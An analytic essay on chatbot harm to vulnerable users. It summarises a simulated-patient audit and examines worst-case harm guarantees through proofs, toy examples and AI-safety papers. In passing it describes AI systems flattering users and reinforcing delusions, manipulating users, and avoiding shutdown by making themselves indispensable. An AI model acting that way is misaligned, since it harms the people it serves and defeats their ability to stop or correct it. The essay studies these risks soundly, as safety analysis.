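*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with simulated users who were already vulnerable. In this audit, named SIM-VAIL, a language model played people with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each simulated user wanted one of six things, such as support for a distorted belief, permission to do something risky, or a chatbot to depend on. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of user and aim three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

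Users with psychosis or mania received the most worrying replies, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder the least worrying. What the user wanted also mattered. Chatbots usually responded safely to obsessive-compulsive users, but did worse when these users wanted to depend on the chatbot or planned something risky. Replies became more worrying as conversations went on, especially for users with mania or psychosis. Healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things received significantly safer replies.

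The choice of chatbot also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of 1.02, almost the lowest possible. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Claude still did best when GPT-5 replaced Anthropic's models as the simulated user and judge. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. Developers have since replaced the models in the audit. When the researchers rewrote a single worrying reply to make it safer, the chatbot's next five replies were also less worrying. Harmful replies to a vulnerable user are therefore not inevitable, even late in a conversation.

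Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that simulated users cannot reproduce the variety of real patients and that the scores do not predict what will happen to any individual. They asked 27 clinicians to rate some of the conversations. The clinicians mostly found them realistic, but their ratings correlated only moderately with the automated judge's (0.49) and with one another's (0.41).

The researchers suggest reading their results as a minimum level of risk. That is doubtful, because they told the simulated users to provoke unsafe replies, which few patients try to do. The audit also measured only what the chatbots said. It could not test whether a conversation might make a healthy person ill, because its healthy users were simulations instructed to act healthy.

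### A trait or a condition

The legal theorist Martha Fineman (2008) argues in *The Vulnerable Subject* that everyone is vulnerable, because everyone has a body that can fail and depends on other people and institutions. She concludes that governments should design institutions on that assumption instead of treating vulnerable people as exceptions. She rejects the approach, common among lawyers and ethicists, of treating vulnerability as a trait of certain groups. US rules on medical research, for example, give extra protection to children and prisoners.

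Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument about online markets in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*. A platform can learn when each customer is easiest to influence and adjust what it shows them. On this view, digital vulnerability comes from the unequal relationship between customer and platform, so even the average consumer is vulnerable.

The usual objection to calling everyone vulnerable is that the word then no longer helps anyone set priorities. Levine and colleagues complained in 2004 that research ethics had come to count so many groups as vulnerable that the label had lost its force. If a developer's clinicians can review 1,000 conversations a day, calling every user vulnerable doesn't help the developer choose which 1,000 to send them.

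The philosopher Florencia Luna avoids the objection in *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009) by describing vulnerability as layers that circumstances can add or remove. The sleepless medical professional had several, including depression, stimulants, 36 hours without sleep and a chatbot that agreed with her. In later work, Luna recommends dealing first with the layers that do the most harm or trigger others. A developer can't remove a user's depression, but it can make the chatbot less flattering and have it suggest that she get some sleep. Everyone can acquire layers, but some people have many more than others, so it is still possible to set priorities.

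In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, the head of psychiatry at the University of Michigan's medical centre says that psychosis often begins when something like a strong drug or a bereavement affects a person with an underlying vulnerability. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use combine with a chatbot's flattery and false statements to produce delusions.

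If they are right, only some people may be capable of becoming psychotic, which would support the view that vulnerability is a trait. But a vulnerability can stay hidden until something triggers it. The Danish student's doctors found no sign of one in his past, and a chatbot would have had even less information. A developer can't write a separate limit for a group whose members nobody can recognise, so in practice it has to assume that anyone might have the trait.

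Even an easily recognised trait may account for only some of the victims. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2 per cent of users have a known illness that makes them 50 times as likely as anyone else to come to serious harm. They should be protected first, but they would make up only about half of the victims, because the other 98 per cent are so numerous. On the evidence so far, risk is very uneven, but a substantial part of it seems to fall on people whom nobody would have identified beforehand.

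### Data that would decide

Providers could measure turnover with data they already have. OpenAI could follow accounts for a year and publish how many of the people flagged each month had never been flagged before. The higher that number, the more it would suggest that susceptibility is a condition many people pass through rather than a lasting trait of a small group.

Accounts don't contain medical histories, so researchers also need health records. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford University that will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment. Dated logs could show whether someone's delusions began before or after their heavy use. The researchers would also need logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well.

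To find out whether chatbots cause the harm, a developer could release a safer version to users in random order, perhaps giving it to 10 million a few weeks before another 10 million. At OpenAI's rate, about 7,000 people in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the safer version reduced that number by 5 per cent, the difference of 350 would be about three times what chance usually produces. The developer would have to check that the safer version had reduced the symptoms, and not only people's willingness to mention them.

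The trial could also distinguish between the two conceptions of vulnerability if participants agreed to link their health records. If the safer version helped only people with a psychiatric history, a limit for that group would prevent most of the harm. If it also prevented first episodes among people with no such history, the guarantee would have to protect users even when neither they nor the developer had any reason to think they were vulnerable.

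## Whether a worst-case guarantee leaves any permissible influence

If nobody can say beforehand whom a chatbot might harm, a cautious developer will want its guarantee to cover more kinds of user. Under the worst-case standard, each kind added to the model class can rule out more messages. One can prove in a few lines that if the class is wide enough, the standard forbids every message except the baseline. But that proof considers every imaginable person, and it is much less clear what follows for real people.

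### How the permissible set shrinks

Call the model class H. Under the worst-case standard, the permissible set contains every message that stays within the tolerance for every model in H:

Perm(H) = {m : D(m, h) ≤ ε for every h in H}.

Adding a model to H adds a condition, so it can remove messages from the set but never restore one. With a tolerance of 0.05, the loan adviser's permissible set shrinks like this:

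| Types of user in the class | Permissible messages |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | A, B and C |
| Ordinary and inexperienced | A and B |
| Ordinary, inexperienced and in acute distress | A |

Now suppose the developer assumes nothing at all about how people respond. Measure harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The class then contains every function that gives each message a harm on that scale, as long as it gives the baseline 0, since the baseline adds no harm compared with itself. The argument runs:

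1. Take any message m other than the baseline.
2. One function in the class gives m a harm of 1 and every other message a harm of 0. It describes a person whom m alone would harm.
3. That harm is above any tolerance below 1, so m is not permissible.
4. The same reasoning applies to every message except the baseline.
5. The baseline adds no harm for anyone, so it is the only permissible message.

Step 2 describes a very strange person. The message "This loan suits you" would ruin him, but "This loan would suit you" would have no effect on him. An unrestricted class still includes him, and testing does little to exclude people like him. Even if a developer tries 10,000 messages on somebody and none does harm, the class still contains a function that matches all 10,000 results and assigns a harm of 1 to the next message.

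A guarantee that limits harm in absolute terms, rather than relative to a baseline, rules out even silence, because silence would harm some people in the class, such as someone who has swallowed poison and asks what to do. Since every other message is also too harmful for somebody, no response is permissible.

The proof requires that the class be unrestricted and that the guarantee cover everyone in it. It also requires that the tolerance be smaller than the greatest harm a message can do, that the system choose its message without randomizing, and that harm depend only on how the person ends up, not on how the message caused it. A worst-case guarantee that still permits advice has to drop at least one of these premises.

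### Bob and the conspiracy videos

A worst-case guarantee can also permit only the baseline when it covers a much smaller class. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an AI system that can change what a person wants. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This is a worst-case standard with a tolerance of zero, applied to one person's possible preferences.

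In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now hates the idea. As a conspiracy theorist he would want the videos, even for times when he had stopped believing in conspiracies. In each round, the two Bobs value the system's choices as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | 10 | −100 |
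| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over n rounds, suppose the system shows the videos k times. The totals are

Bob as he is: 10(n − k) − 100k = 10n − 110k

Bob as a conspiracy theorist: −100(n − k) + 100k = −100n + 200k.

Inaction gives the present Bob 10n points and the other Bob −100n. Each showing leaves the present Bob 110 points worse off than inaction would, so only inaction passes the test. The other Bob loses heavily from inaction, but his loss can't rule it out, because the test compares every policy with inaction.

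The test does prevent something bad. A system that maximised the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment would accept −100 in the first round to gain 100 in each later one. Over three or more rounds, this gives a higher total than leaving him alone.

But the same numbers also fit a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but she does once she has energy. Again, only inaction meets the guarantee, although many people would be glad of the trainer. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not be enough to tell good influence from bad.

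A worst-case guarantee still permits some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and a system could talk Taylor into either. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so persuasion in either direction is permissible. Charlie drinks less water than he wants to, and a system can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. A moderate amount of this is also permissible, because Charlie would not rate the result below the system's inaction in any state he could reach. The guarantee can therefore permit a tactic that many people would call manipulative, if every version of the person accepts the outcome.

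### A case where only manipulation fails

Adding a human model sometimes removes the bad policies and leaves the good ones. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe an assistant that must work out which of three actions its user wants. It can ask honestly and do as it is told, or it can manipulate the user, which distorts the request, and then correct for the distortion.

One example uses two models of the user, which differ in how manipulation distorts the user's request. An assistant that manipulates the user and corrects for the distortion scores above 2/3 if it has assumed the right model, but −2/3 if the other model is true. Shutting down scores 0. If the guarantee must hold under both models, manipulation fails it because it can leave the user worse off than shutdown. Asking honestly and obeying scores 2/3 under either model, so it meets the guarantee.

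The worst-case rule still permits honesty because the two models predict the same behavior when nobody manipulates people. The rule excludes policies that depend on a fact about people on which the models differ, and in this example only the manipulative policies do. Adding a third model, of someone who misstates what he wants even when asked honestly, could make obedience risky too.

### The parallel in privacy

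Privacy researchers found a similar impossibility. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this standard. In her example, somebody who already knows that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out Gross's height from a table of average heights, even if the data do not include her. Any useful statistic would disclose something about a person to someone with the right background knowledge, just as any message would harm some conceivable person.

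Dwork replaced the absolute promise with a relative one. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor, such as 1.1. People may still work out Gross's height, but rarely because she took part. The promise holds for every person, no matter what anyone else knows.

A limit on added harm is already relative, but the proof still rules it out. Differential privacy works because it also limits how much one person's data can affect the published result. One person changes a head count by at most one, so the publisher adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. A developer has no comparable known limit on how much one sentence can change a reader.

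### Leaving out implausible theories

A developer could keep only the human models that the evidence makes plausible. Suppose four theories of how people respond to a new message are still in play, and each predicts a different harm to the user it affects most:

| Theory | Credence | Highest added harm to any user |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Third | 0.12 | 0.04 |
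| Fourth | 0.03 | 0.40 |

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised system that would handle this choice pessimistically. It starts with the most credible theory and adds the next most credible until their combined credence exceeds a chosen level, then plans for the worst theory in that set. If the level is 95 per cent, the system needs only the first three theories, whose combined credence is 97 per cent. The worst harm among them is 0.04, so the message passes at a tolerance of 0.05. If the level is 98 per cent, the system must also include the fourth theory, and the message fails.

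This method is suited to cases where we don't know which theory is true, but not to handling known differences between people. Each theory in the table has to describe the whole population, including its rarest members, so that leaving out a theory never excludes rare users from the guarantee.

A pessimistic system can still speak. When every action could be worthless under some theory in the set, Cohen and Hutter's system lets a mentor, such as a human expert, decide. They prove that the system eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero.

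They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic system will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, though the mentor might. The proof resembles the one about the permissible set. For each kind of event, the class includes a theory that the world is normal until the event happens and worthless afterwards. If the event happens and what follows still has value, the theory is refuted. An adviser built this way could make the kinds of recommendation that a trusted human adviser has already made without disaster, but not most new kinds.

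The level of pessimism has to be very high, however. Write β for that level, w for the initial credence in the true theory, and c for the initial credence in the disaster theory as a fraction of w. The chance that the promise fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, β must be 99.999 per cent to keep this below 1 per cent. If β is 95 per cent, the formula gives 50, which guarantees nothing. The system also couldn't be built as described, because a powerful version would need far too much computation.

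*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. To be sure of not underestimating a danger, the committee has to listen to its most worried member. It can safely ignore a worried member only once the evidence has made that person's theory implausible enough.

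Their rule goes down the list of theories from the most credible to the least, and keeps a theory in the set if its credence is at least a fraction α of the running total. If α is less than δ times the initial credence in the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the set, and the highest risk that any theory in the set predicts is at least as high as the real risk.

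In the example, suppose the developer began with a credence of 0.25 in each theory and wants to be 95 per cent sure of the bound. Then α must be below 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.0125. The fourth theory has a credence of 0.03, so it stays in and the message fails. More evidence could bring that credence below the cut-off, and the message would then pass. Neither bound is useful if the true theory was never on the list.

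Bengio and colleagues tested their rule in a simulated game. An agent could choose among ten levers up to 25 times, and the machine exploded if a reward was too high. With α close to 0, the rule kept many theories and rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true risk of 50 per cent and rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. The researchers list excessive caution as an unsolved problem.

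### Limiting how much a message can do

Real people tend to respond in similar ways to similar messages. A developer can build this into the class by assuming that each unit of influence, such as one sentence of advice beyond the fact sheet, adds at most L of harm for anyone. A message of s units then adds at most L × s of harm, so any message of up to ε/L units stays within the tolerance ε. If L is 0.01 and ε is 0.05, the adviser may send anybody up to five sentences of advice.

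This permits mild influence on everyone, but L must be accurate for the most sensitive person in the class. If message B is four sentences long and adds 0.20 of harm for borrowers in distress, L is at least 0.05 per sentence, and the adviser may send only one sentence. If a rarer kind of user is ten times as sensitive, even one sentence is too many. Trials that leave out vulnerable people will underestimate L.

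The cap also treats good and bad influence alike. A firm warning about a fraudulent lender counts as much toward the cap as a sales pitch of the same length. Counting words or sentences is also at best a rough measure of influence, because adding the single word "not" to "You should sign this today" reverses the advice.

Developers can avoid relying on how people respond to a message by limiting what it can lead to. Suppose harm means money lost, and a lender guarantees that no customer can lose more than £100. If £100 is within the tolerance, every message passes, even if the guarantee covers every conceivable borrower. This limit is the closest equivalent to knowing that one person changes a head count by at most one. It works for loans and purchases, but a spending limit can't contain the harm when a chatbot reinforces a delusion.

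### Using a realistic baseline

Many borrowers would never have seen a neutral fact sheet and, without the AI adviser, might have gone to a broker working on commission. Suppose the broker would lead 25 in every 100 borrowers in distress into a bad loan they would have avoided with the fact sheet, and that these 25 include everyone B would mislead. Compared with the broker, B adds no harm, so it passes. C misleads 70 in 100, so it adds at least 0.45 and still fails.

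With a realistic baseline, a message gets credit for improving on what people would otherwise get. The proof still applies, though, because it holds for any baseline. If the class is unrestricted and the baseline is the broker's pitch, then the pitch is the only permissible message. Even the fact sheet fails, because some conceivable borrower would do worse with it than with the pitch. A realistic baseline helps only if the developer has already restricted the class.

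It also makes the promise depend on the competition. The worse the local brokers are, the more harm the adviser may do.

A system might worsen the baseline it is judged against. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI system could avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable. They therefore require that shutting it down never leave the user worse off, on average, than a neutral level. Similarly, a companion chatbot that has gradually replaced a lonely man's friends will look beneficial if the alternative is having nobody to talk to. The developer should instead compare his life now with his life before he started using it.

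### Counting only influence that bypasses reasoning

The guarantee could ignore harm that results from a person's own reasoning. If B gives honest reasons and a borrower weighs them and chooses badly, the loss would not count. This permits most ordinary advice again and brings what the guarantee forbids closer to what people usually mean by manipulation.

Whether a guarantee against bypassing people's reasoning escapes the proof depends on how the developer defines bypassing. If the definition depends on the listener's reaction, then for any message, an unrestricted class of listeners includes someone whose reasoning it would bypass, such as a man who panics at the word "debt", and the proof still applies. If the definition depends only on the message, such as whether it contains a false deadline, every message without a forbidden tactic is permissible, whoever reads it.

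The second definition is in effect a ban on tactics, which works for all conceivable people but does nothing about harm from honest messages such as B. The developer could also ban selective reporting of true facts, but an inspector would struggle to check for it because every honest summary leaves something out.

Another option is to count only results that the person would reject on reflection. The loan example already does this, and the proof still applies. Establishing what people would think on reflection is also very difficult. Carroll and colleagues note that the philosopher Roderick Firth thought an ideal judge would have to be omniscient, and nobody can consult such a judge. One could instead infer people's ideal preferences from their behaviour, but this requires an accurate account of how people err, which researchers have shown can't be derived from behaviour alone.

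### Relying on consent

Patients consent to operations that would otherwise be assaults. The loan adviser could likewise ask for consent, warning users that its recommendations lead about one in five people in acute distress to take a loan they would regret, and send B only to those who accept the risk. Adults who understand the warning would then be able to get the recommendation again, and would be responsible for what they do with it.

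Asking for consent is itself a message, so an unrestricted class of users includes someone whom the question would harm. The developer can deal with that by making the question part of the baseline. A bigger practical problem is that distress may impair the judgement that makes consent meaningful, and distressed users are the ones the warning is about.

Influence can also produce consent after the fact. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant has spent months soothing her worries about her health, it has helped cause her new request. Counting only consent she gave before the influence began would exclude such consent, but it would also hold her to her old views even if she had changed her mind for good reasons.

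Early consent can also turn out badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant can encourage him to become one, and he would agree to that now, but he will hate it once he is a poet.

Continuing consent, where the user can stop the system at any time, is more robust. Carey and Everitt call a user vigilant if they ask the system to shut down whenever letting it continue would leave them worse off. They prove that a system never leaves the user worse off on average than shutdown would, however the user's values change, if and only if it obeys shutdown requests and keeps the user vigilant. This assumes that the change in values doesn't itself undermine vigilance. If the system lacks either property, they can construct values under which it does worse than shutdown, much as the permissible-set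 proof constructs a victim for each message.

A stop button protects a very wide range of conceivable users without forbidding influence. But it assumes that the user notices when to stop, and manipulation can take away that ability. Shutdown also can't undo harm a message did as soon as the user read it. A stop button therefore works better against a long conversation that slowly goes wrong than against a single sentence that leads someone in distress to sign a contract.

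### Sending the message only sometimes

The last option is to choose the message at random. B's worst added harm is 0.20, so if the adviser sends B a quarter of the time and the fact sheet otherwise, the expected added harm to a borrower in distress is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, which is within the tolerance. A quarter of the other users would still get the recommendation.

The calculation covers a single conversation. If a borrower in distress visits 20 times and faces an independent 5 per cent risk each time, the chance of at least one bad loan is 64 per cent. To keep that chance within 5 per cent, the adviser could send B only about once in 80 conversations.

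The adviser could instead draw lots once for each user, so that 5 per cent always receive B and the rest only ever receive the fact sheet. Nobody's expected harm could then exceed 0.05, however often they return, because harm can't exceed 1 and everyone has a 95 per cent chance of getting only the fact sheet. This holds even for an unrestricted class, so a guarantee covering all conceivable people can still permit some influence. But only about 15 users in 1,000 would find a cheaper loan, instead of 297.

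A lottery also permits messages that nobody should send. C's worst added harm is 0.70, so in a single conversation the adviser could send it with a probability of about one in 14 and stay within the tolerance. The lottery makes harm less likely for each person but no less severe when it happens. A borrower misled by a false deadline still loses the full £2,000, however unlikely she was to receive the message.

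### Conceivable people and actual ones

The proof shows that a developer can't truthfully promise that its system will stay within a small tolerance for every conceivable person and also give whatever honest advice seems useful. If a worst-case guarantee permits advice, it relies on an assumption about people, a limit on what can happen to them, a narrower definition of harm, or a lottery. The developer should say which, because customers can't judge the promise otherwise.

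The proof shows much less about actual people, because it needs a separate victim for every message and there are far more messages than people. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible strings of ten words. If each of eight billion people had a million different states, and a different string was harmful in each state, that would rule out only 8 × 10¹⁵ strings. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁵ made sense, 10²⁵ would be left, and almost all of them would be permissible.

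In practice, the permissible set could be empty if a whole category of useful messages would harm an actual person, or if two people need opposite advice from a system that can't tell them apart. The anxious woman and the man developing a delusion are an invented example of the second kind of case. Bob is a third kind, because his two possible selves disagree so sharply that only inaction satisfies both. Finding out how common such cases are would take experiments and case records, since the proof gives no reason to expect any particular frequency.

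The proof does not settle whether the loan adviser could use a modified version of B. A version that gives the same reasons and also suggests waiting a week might add less than 0.05 of harm for borrowers in distress and still help most of the 297 users who stood to gain. The developer can find out only by writing that message and testing it, with proper safeguards, on people in distress.
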